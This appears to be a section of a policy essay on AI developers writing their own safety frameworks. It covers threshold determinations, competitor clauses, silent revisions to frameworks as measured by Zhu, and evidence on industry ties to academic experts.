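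METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this determination on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

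The dates are consistent with the suspicion that a company will be slow to rule against itself, but also with ordinary reluctance to announce a result from noisy data. An earlier version of the prospectus had already warned that Anthropic might soon meet the threshold. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is evidence against the suspicion. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it declared that Astra had reached it, which committed the company to stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI may have had mixed motives, since a warning about a model's power also advertises the model, but it did apply its own rule at some disadvantage to itself.

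In these decisions, as under the Code, the provider makes the first assessment, but the review that follows differs. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination", although the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors' models. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review a determination and a board committee may oversee it, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Under the Code, a provider must send its reasoning to the Commission, which can challenge it.

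### Outside evaluation and the conduct of rivals

The texts differ more sharply on outside evaluation. The Code requires it unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been assessed, or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. A report meets the redaction condition if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The company's own officials therefore largely decide whether a review is required, although the Trust can also request one at any time. The rules for the review itself are fairly demanding. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who receive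 a nearly complete version of the report and may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships there.

Companies sometimes go beyond what their written rules require. Anthropic arranged METR's study before it announced that it had crossed the threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra before release. But a company can drop a voluntary practice without breaking any rule, including SB 53's requirement that it comply with its own framework.

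The clauses on competitors are the strongest evidence of a developer's point of view. Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a promise "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The 2026 policy firmly requires Anthropic to delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but the duty ends if it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second, all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, and Anthropic must match them or wait. Neither duty applies if even one close competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

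OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to lower a safeguard if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without one. OpenAI must announce the change, find that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. The Code gives signatories no comparable permission. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, whatever their rivals do.

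Part of that difference reflects what each author could control rather than bias. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, identifies the company's main justification as a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones may set the pace, and society may be no safer. That argument could persuade even a disinterested author who had to write rules for one company. It applies less to the Commission, because the AI Act binds every provider on the EU market and a careful firm has less reason to fear that others will escape the rules.

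The argument still leaves Anthropic much discretion. It must judge how far ahead it is and how safe its rivals are, and it admits that its information is often poor. It also has money at stake in that judgement. An independent author who accepted the collective action problem could have written the same exception and asked someone else to decide when it applied, which none of the three companies did.

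Competitors' actions can also lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a rival's protection if it is much better and has a reasonable cost. This promise is weaker than the duties to delay because Anthropic doesn't have to hold back a model while it tries.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

In a broader test, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) assessed the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs the whole process.

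The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 52 percent if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for risks nobody had yet identified.

The assessment cannot show whether company authorship caused the low scores, because companies wrote all twelve frameworks and there was no comparison group written by outsiders for similar firms. The spread from 8 to 35 percent must come from something else, such as money, staff or seriousness. The benchmark is also demanding, and a framework written by an independent expert might fail some of the same criteria. Nuclear engineers can quantify many risks because they have decades of operating records,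 while AI developers have little experience of the disasters they are trying to prevent.

The best company scored 35 percent but could have reached 52 percent, because at least one competitor had already done better on each criterion that makes up the difference. A company might have lacked time or disagreed about the practice, but it could have copied the text. The gap between 52 and 100 percent is harder to interpret. It might reflect immature science, a shared commercial interest, or criteria that don't suit AI well.

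The three common gaps are also mixed evidence. A numerical limit on risk or a fixed point for pausing could later stop a profitable release, so a commercial motive would explain why companies avoid them. It explains less well why companies fail to look for unknown risks, since looking mostly takes researchers' time. The scores also measure only documents, and a company may test its models more carefully than its framework requires or ignore the framework altogether.

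### Evidence from chemicals and medicine

Workplace exposure limits are a parallel case. Since the 1940s the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private association, has published Threshold Limit Values, the airborne chemical concentrations that it believes nearly all workers can breathe repeatedly without harm. These were only recommendations until 1971, when the US government turned about 400 of them into law. The association drew its members from government and universities, so the people who wrote the limits were formally independent experts.

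Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem examined the association's records in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988) and found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting the limits for 104 substances, and that for 15 of these the documentation relied on them alone. Castleman and Ziem asked for copies and mostly failed to get them. Employees of Dow and DuPont, listed as consultants, had taken the main responsibility for limits on chemicals that their own employers made. The companies had little formal power over the final text, but they supplied the evidence and did some of the drafting.

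S. A. Roach and S. M. Rappaport then asked whether the limits were safe, in *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990). They extracted 158 pairs of figures from the human studies cited in the association's 1976 documentation. Each pair linked a level of exposure to the share of workers with adverse effects. Only 11 of the studies of exposure at or below the limit showed no adverse effects, and in 8 every exposed worker was affected. The limits correlated strongly with the exposures measured in the cited workplaces but poorly with how many people fell ill. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had tended to set limits at levels industry could already achieve.

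This is the clearest measured example of an author writing down existing practice, but neither study compared the association with a similar body free of corporate influence. A committee without any company data might also have hesitated to recommend a level that no factory could reach. No one can yet repeat Roach and Rappaport's test on AI, because it requires a record of people harmed at known levels of exposure.

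Anthropic's policy, however, allows a rough version of the comparison, because the company lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, the company recommends security roughly at RAND SL4, a level meant to withstand standard operations by the most capable state hackers. It commits to protections at least as strong as the ones it already uses against less skilled attackers. The company has therefore published an estimate of the gap between what it promises and what it thinks is needed, whereas the hygienists left outsiders to discover theirs.

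Better statistics are available in medicine, where Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined earlier studies of drug and device research in a Cochrane review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017). Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions overall (1.19 to 1.51).

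The sponsored studies scored no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they did better on blinding, which means not telling patients and doctors who receives which treatment. Companies may get good results in other ways, such as testing their drug against a weak alternative or too low a dose of a competing drug. Some of the difference may also be innocent, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed.

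Clinical guidelines are more like safety norms than trials are, because they tell practitioners what to do. Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) reviewed the link between authors' financial conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations. For guidelines the relative risk was 1.26, but the interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the data fit either a large effect or none. Pooling guidelines with advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews gave the same estimate with a narrower interval, 1.09 to 1.44.

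These ratios do not transfer directly to AI, because the medical studies count favourable verdicts on products, whereas a safety framework sets the standard for the verdict. Most conflicted guideline authors are doctors who receive payments from a company, while an AI company writes its safety framework itself. That might make the effect larger, although readers are also more wary when they know the company wrote the text. The direction of the effect does carry over, as does the finding that competent work can still favour whoever paid for it. The chemical limits are also a warning for those who want independent experts to write the rules, because such experts can still produce a biased text if companies supply most of their evidence.

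### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that they wrote these norms when few others were ready to. Anthropic published its policy in 2023, two years before California or the EU had comparable rules in force. As late as September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks and found only one source that had proposed criteria for judging them. An independent author in 2023 would have had little to read and few models to test. Anthropic also hoped other companies would draw on its example, and it reported its own lapses, which a company interested only in appearances might have hidden.

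Barkett and colleagues grant that expertise is concentrated in the laboratories and that the gap between them and outsiders widens each year, but they draw the opposite conclusion and want funding for outside evaluators who do not need a company's permission for access. METR's study suggests that access can close some of the gap, since outsiders reached a view on a difficult threshold within months, though only because Anthropic gave them access.

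The reply explains why developers wrote the rules in 2023. It is a weaker defence of particular clauses in 2026, because nobody needs secret knowledge of a model to require an outside evaluation or to decide who should judge a competitor's safety. Anthropic partly agrees with its critics about who should judge competitors. Its policy recommends that third parties determine which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether the case is good enough. Until such a body exists, the policy leaves that decision with Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

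## What it means for a norm to be stable

The second half of premise 2 is that developers' norms change too easily. They do change often. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists five versions of Anthropic's policy that took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and Anthropic needed no outsider's consent for any of them. But frequent revision may be healthy in a young field, so the complaint holds only if people who rely on a norm cannot work out what it requires today or how it differs from last month's version.

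### Stability, rigidity, agreement and compliance

A norm is stable to the extent that its meaning is predictable and its changes are visible and reasoned. Its meaning is predictable if informed readers who apply it to the same facts usually reach the same answer, without waiting for the developer to announce one. Its changes are visible and reasoned if a reader can find out which requirement changed, in which direction and why.

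Stability differs from rigidity, which only means that the text stays the same. The AI Act's demand for "an adequate level" of cybersecurity could go unamended for twenty years and still leave providers unsure which protections are enough. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals, changes often, but *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One goal was to build an in-house method of finding ways around its safeguards by January 2027. Anthropic finished it on 6 October 2026 and took it off the Roadmap on 19 October, but kept the original wording and target date in the archive with an explanation.

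Agreement between companies is also distinct from predictability. The six companies that signed the White House accord all endorsed "robust" internal controls, but each may mean something different by the word. A company that promises to test every model every three months has made a predictable promise even if no competitor makes the same one.

Compliance concerns what people do about a norm. Drivers often break a speed limit whose meaning nobody disputes. A company can also do more than its policy requires. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said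 no security incident had prompted the delay. Nine months earlier the company had deleted its written pledge to pause. The November measures may have made the world safer, but the policy gave readers little basis for predicting them and gives no basis for insisting on them next time.

### How Zhu measured silent revision

Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether readers can see the changes developers make to their safety frameworks. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' public frameworks, nine companion documents, and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Zhu could not find three known versions. Seven companies had revised their frameworks at least once, which gave nineteen pairs of successive versions, and Zhu traced twelve of them. The pairs left out included five for which Anthropic had published a redline, a copy of the document with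 every edit marked.

The study tracks individual commitments, statements in which the company binds itself to a practice, either strongly ("we will") or weakly ("we may"). For each pair of versions, Zhu looked for every commitment from the earlier version in the later one, then looked for new commitments. This produced 710 entries, which Zhu coded as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated (to another document or a non-binding section), or added.

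A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strongly the company is bound, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, changing "we will test" to "we may test" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

Zhu then classified each change by what someone would learn from reading only the company's own account of the revision. A change was "announced" if that reader would learn which commitment had changed and in what direction. It was "partly announced" if the account named the commitment or its general class but left out the substance or direction of the change, and "silent" if the account didn't identify even the class.

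Let A, P and S be the numbers of announced, partly announced and silent changes, and let M = A + P + S be the total number of material changes. Zhu defines two silent revision rates:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

Partial announcements count as announcements in the lenient rate but not in the strict rate. The difference between the rates, P / M, is therefore the share of changes that the company mentioned only vaguely.

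Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to version 3.0, in February 2026, contained 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (27 + 31) / 86, or 67 percent. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes Anthropic did not mention, is 27 / 86, or 31 percent. Anthropic's account was long, at more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count, but it still left changes unidentified. For example, it never identified the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, and the account did not connect the two.

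### What the study found

Zhu could calculate the rates for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four were revisions by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
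| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

So a reader who relied on the companies' accounts would have missed 30 percent of the material changes entirely and had only a vague idea of another 34 percent. The figures depend on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

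Itemised changelogs did slightly better than prose announcements, with strict rates of 61 and 70 percent, but eight pairs are too few to rule out chance. A redline was the clearest remedy. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. A reader with only the changelog and version history would have missed one change completely and learned only the general subject of another.

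Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Zhu's rules push this figure up a little, because they count a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70 percent. Both percentages leave out the 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the weakening share of all material changes falls to about 48 percent. Companies mostly loosened old promises while making new ones, and these counts don't measure whether the new promises were worth as much as the old.

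By the strict rate, companies were silent about 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. By the lenient rate, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. So companies were about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but when they mentioned a weakening, they more often left out what had changed or in which direction. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight pairs, although the margin in Anthropic's 2026 revision was only two points and that revision had only four strengthenings.

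Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may simply be proud of the new features. They may also record a revision by theme, as they planned it, and lose track of the individual promises that changed within each theme.

### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu is the study's only author, and no other person coded the commitments independently. Zhu wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputed cases. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding and repeated it three times as a check, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Anthropic, one of the companies under study, makes all three models. Its first revision has the second-lowest rates in the table and its 2026 revision is in the middle, which doesn't settle whether the coding favoured the company.

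The Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about whether a company had announced them. On the second question, the two models that coded the sample had Krippendorff's alpha scores of 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affects the strict rate. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate moved only from 67 to 64 percent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent. It is safer to conclude that companies' accounts leave out or blur a large part of what changes than to rely on either percentage.

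The study also has no comparison group. Nobody has calculated the same rate for, say, banks' lending policies or hospitals' safety manuals, so 64 percent could be unusually high or ordinary.

Anyone who has both versions of a document can find unannounced changes by comparing them, as Zhu did and as at least one non-profit monitor does routinely. But readers do not always have both versions. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier texts of its compliance document, so nobody can check its changelog against them. In March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different file under the same version number. Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled the best existing ones.

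### Google DeepMind's lost "2x"

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Until September 2025, a model reached it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development so that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" in this way, and progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels.

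Suppose AI progress is running at 1.8 times its average rate for 2020 to 2024. Under the old wording, a reader knew the baseline and roughly how much acceleration counted, and could reasonably argue that 1.8 was close enough to 2 to deserve an explanation. Under the new wording, the reader must first guess which years are "historical". If the company picks a recent period of fast progress as its baseline, the same rate of progress might amount to hardly any acceleration.

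Zhu coded the change as a weakening. It is debatable whether removing the number weakened the definition, because "e.g." made 2x only an example, and a vague threshold can in principle take effect earlier than a precise one. Removing "can" is a clearer weakening, since a model that is able to speed up research no longer meets the definition until someone has used it to do so. The change also clearly made the definition less predictable. As the previous section described, METR could estimate how fast research at Anthropic was advancing and compare the result with a stated doubling. An outsider could make the same estimate for Google DeepMind but would have no stated figure to compare it with.

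Google DeepMind may have had a good reason for the revision. Perhaps its staff found that nobody could measure the 2020–2024 rate well enough to detect a doubling. If so, a sentence explaining this would have made the revision reasoned and been useful to other companies with similar thresholds.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to keep them safe. In version 2.0, in October 2024, the corresponding passage became a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", if necessary with substitute safeguards that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Other passages about pausing remained, and in May 2025 Anthropic still described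 its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the general pledge and split the document into the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. This time the company announced the change, and Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and that was inconclusive too.
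- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which judged protection against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI's analysts disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, since they thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow. They also valued what Anthropic added, above all a regular public report on the overall risk from its models.

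Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge was a fairly good example of visible, reasoned change. Anthropic published the old and new texts with a long explanation, and Zhu coded the removal as announced. The pledge's main weakness was that readers had disagreed for years about what it meant. GovAI points out that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. On that reading, the pledge had been conditional on rivals' behaviour since 2024.

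Many people had not read it that way. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that it was easy to get the impression the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. One reader, commenting on the post on the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them in this way. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Zvi Mowshowitz's report, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

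An unannounced policy change can mislead people later. Firstpost reported in 2026 that Anthropic was giving up its commitment to pause, and quoted the 2023 wording as if it had still been in force. According to Zhu, Anthropic had removed that wording from the policy sixteen months earlier. If Anthropic had listed the change in 2024, the argument over what the pledge meant could have happened then, when the company had less at stake.

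Under this definition, a company could abandon every safeguard it has, publish an eloquent explanation and still count as having stable norms, so a stable norm is not necessarily a good one. Stability allows outsiders to see what a company has given up and to argue about it, but doesn't guarantee that they will win the argument.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53 and the EU Code both regulate how developers revise their safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law (*California Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) does not define "material modification" or require a developer to keep the old version online. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith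 and they were reasonable in the circumstances. That rule could apply to a company that claimed to follow a promise it had dropped, but not to one that dropped the promise and said little about it.

The Code requires more. Under its safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, every update to a signatory's framework must come with a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". Once its model is on the market, a signatory must also review its framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. The review must record any times the company failed to follow the framework, and why. The signatory must give the unredacted text of each update to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business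 days.

A company can satisfy the duty to justify a change without listing what it changed. Microsoft's 2026 changelog contained the entry "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The entry gives a subject and a reason, but omits that Microsoft had previously promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promised to do so at least every twelve. Meta's changelog for the same year recorded that the measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which shows what the company gave up even though the entry gives no reason.

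Zhu therefore proposes a duty of enumeration, under which a developer would list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. The Code's word "how" could be read to require this, but a company could also satisfy it with a general description. Zhu suggests that a redline would be enough, but that seems too generous, because a redline marks every edit without showing which ones matter. In the small revision Zhu checked, the redline marked fifteen passages, six of which were only editorial. In a major revision, a reader might have to sort through hundreds.

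There is little sign so far that the existing duties have helped. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused. In June 2026, six months after the law took effect, xAI made 44 material changes, and Zhu found no published account of them. One removed a numerical limit on how often a model may give dishonest answers in a standard test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies, had already criticised an earlier xAI revision for replacing "would" with "may". It also observed that, without a change log, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

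A company may also be able to choose which document the duty covers. GovAI notes that Anthropic meets its statutory obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If that document is the company's framework under SB 53, the duty to justify changes may not apply to the better-known policy that contained the pledge to pause.

### Would stability lock in immature science?

Opponents of early standards worry that stable norms would preserve today's mistakes. Anthropic's laboratory trial illustrates the problem, because more powerful models are already available by the time such a study produces a result. A committee that had defined "dangerous biological capability" in 2024 might have chosen the quick knowledge tests that most of Anthropic's models now pass and that settle very little. GovAI also warns the industry against committing to one approach too early.

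Norms that are stable in this sense can still change. A company that drops a test and publishes the reason spares others from repeating the mistake. The Code's drafters tried to allow for such changes. They called identifying the best methods "an evolving challenge" and wanted more efficient methods that are at least as safe to count as advances in the state of the art. When the Commission published the Code, its chairs called for a regular mechanism for updating the safety chapter, in a statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

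It is harder to give a norm a predictable meaning when the science is immature, because no wording can make an inconclusive test conclusive. But a norm can specify what the company must do when the evidence is inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards. A written rule to do this every time would let outsiders predict the company's decision even if they couldn't predict the test result, and the rule would still apply if the tests changed. It would also cost the company money whenever the tests were poor, giving it a reason to improve them.

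A more serious form of the objection is that a company required to list every promise it weakens can avoid embarrassment by making fewer precise promises. A developer that commits to testing "as appropriate" can test less often without having a change to report, unlike one that commits to testing at every doubling of computing power. A duty to list changes could therefore make norms vaguer even as it makes changes easier to see. The Code partly guards against this by requiring measurable risk tiers, so providers cannot rely entirely on vague wording. SB 53 requires thresholds but does not require them to be measurable, so in California the pressure for precise wording would have to come from outside the statute.

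## What counts as an independent expert

Premise 3 is that some experts are both independent enough and informed enough to interpret AI safety norms. A practical test of independence is what a person would lose by publishing a conclusion a company disliked, and who could take it away. An employee of the company might lose their salary. A professor who studies a model on terms the company set might lose access to the company's next model.

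### Five kinds of independence

The test needs repeating for each kind of dependence, because a person can be free in one respect and tied in another.

| Kind | How it can fail | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A company pays the expert or funds the expert's laboratory | Grants, fees, gifts and shares, with amounts and dates |
| Employment and career | The expert works for a company, recently did, or hopes to | Past and present posts, and jobs taken soon after the work |
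| Access | A company supplies the data or the model and can withdraw it | The written terms: who can end the access, and who can edit the findings |
| Ideas | Training and colleagues make one answer seem obvious | Who taught, funds and reviews the expert, and whether critics from another school have tested the claim |
| Governments | A state nominates, pays or can remove the expert | Nomination papers, budgets, and who approves the final text |

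Financial ties are easier to trace than a shared way of thinking, because money usually leaves records and a way of thinking leaves almost none. An expert's independence also depends on what they are judging. A researcher with a Google grant has an obvious conflict of interest in judging Google's safety tests and a less obvious one in judging OpenAI's, since a finding against a rival may help Google.

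### How many academics have ties to AI companies

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, made an early count of computer science professors with technology industry funding. Their title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. They listed all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, then searched web pages and CVs for grants or awards from fourteen technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received money from these companies at some point. Also counting doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, raised the figure to 125 of 148 (84 percent).

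The figures were higher for professors who had published on the ethics of AI. Companies had directly funded 19 of the 33 whose funding was known (58 percent), and 32 of the 33 had a past or present financial tie. But the rate of direct funding was also 58 percent among AI researchers generally, so the ethicists were no more dependent on it than their colleagues.

These percentages leave out the 118 professors whose funding was unknown. The share of all 267 professors who had taken company money would be 29 percent if none of those 118 had, and 73 percent if all of them had. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected in the field, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

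Counting papers instead of researchers gives a much smaller share with company funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The two studies are compatible because the first permanently counts a professor who took one Google grant in 2012 as funded, while the second counts only the papers that acknowledged the grant. The second figure is also a lower bound, because authors don't always acknowledge their funders.

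Funding is only one of the ties between academics and AI companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that 38 percent of papers at leading AI conferences had a company co-author in 2020, up from 22 percent in 2000. Nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Companies built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010, largely because universities could not afford the computing power. The data end by 2022, before the investment boom that followed ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to current levels.

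The most careful recent measurement of industry ties comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough that the journal's rules would call for disclosure. They found that 49 percent of the articles had such ties, but readers could have learned of them from the article itself in only 20 percent. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie.

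Even this search missed a lot of company funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the articles, only 14 percent of the years of company funding listed there appeared in other public sources.

These numbers don't refute premise 3, which requires only some suitable people. In the social media study, 79 percent of authors had no detected tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company support. But authors with six or more of these prominent articles almost always had a tie. A committee that recruits the best-known researchers will therefore tend to recruit those closest to industry, and it can't rely on a blank declaration as evidence that someone has no ties.

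### Whether the ties change conclusions

None of these counts shows that a funded researcher reached a different conclusion than an unfunded one would have. Abdalla and Abdalla explicitly did not claim that technology companies set out to influence academics. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because litigation forced the companies to release internal documents, and nothing similar has happened with technology companies.

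Money can also distort a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 professors each publish one paper a year on safety thresholds, and 50 favour strict thresholds while 50 favour loose ones. A company then funds 30 of the professors who favour loose thresholds, and each of them publishes two papers a year instead of one. The strict side still publishes 50 papers, but the loose side now publishes 80, or 62 percent of the total. Everyone has written honestly, but a policymaker who surveys the literature sees a majority that does not exist among the professors. Mohamed Abdalla told EUobserver, in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), that academics who are critical of technology companies are less likely to seek their money, so the more favourable view becomes inflated.

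Companies might also influence which questions researchers ask. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties unusually common in studies of why people share false news, and unusually rare in studies of how platforms behave. In the other three areas they examined, industry ties were about as common as expected by chance. This pattern would suit a company that preferred to discuss its users' failings rather than its product's, but it would also arise if companies shared data suited to studying why people share false news. The researchers acknowledged that they had not shown causation.

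Medicine is ahead of AI in studying funding bias, because medical researchers have compared the conclusions of sponsored and unsponsored studies. Researchers could run a similar comparison in AI by giving funded and unfunded experts the same anonymised test results and asking them whether the model had crossed a given threshold. A consistent gap between the two groups' answers would be direct evidence of bias, although it would not show whether funding had changed the experts' views or gone to experts who already held them.

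The European Commission's first expert group on AI, set up in 2018, shows why a list of funders can mislead. EUobserver reported that 26 of its 56 members represented business and at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Luciano Floridi, whose Oxford laboratory had received money from Google and Microsoft, and Andrea Renda, who held a Google-funded chair, both denied that funders had influenced them. The Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence because they contained personal data.

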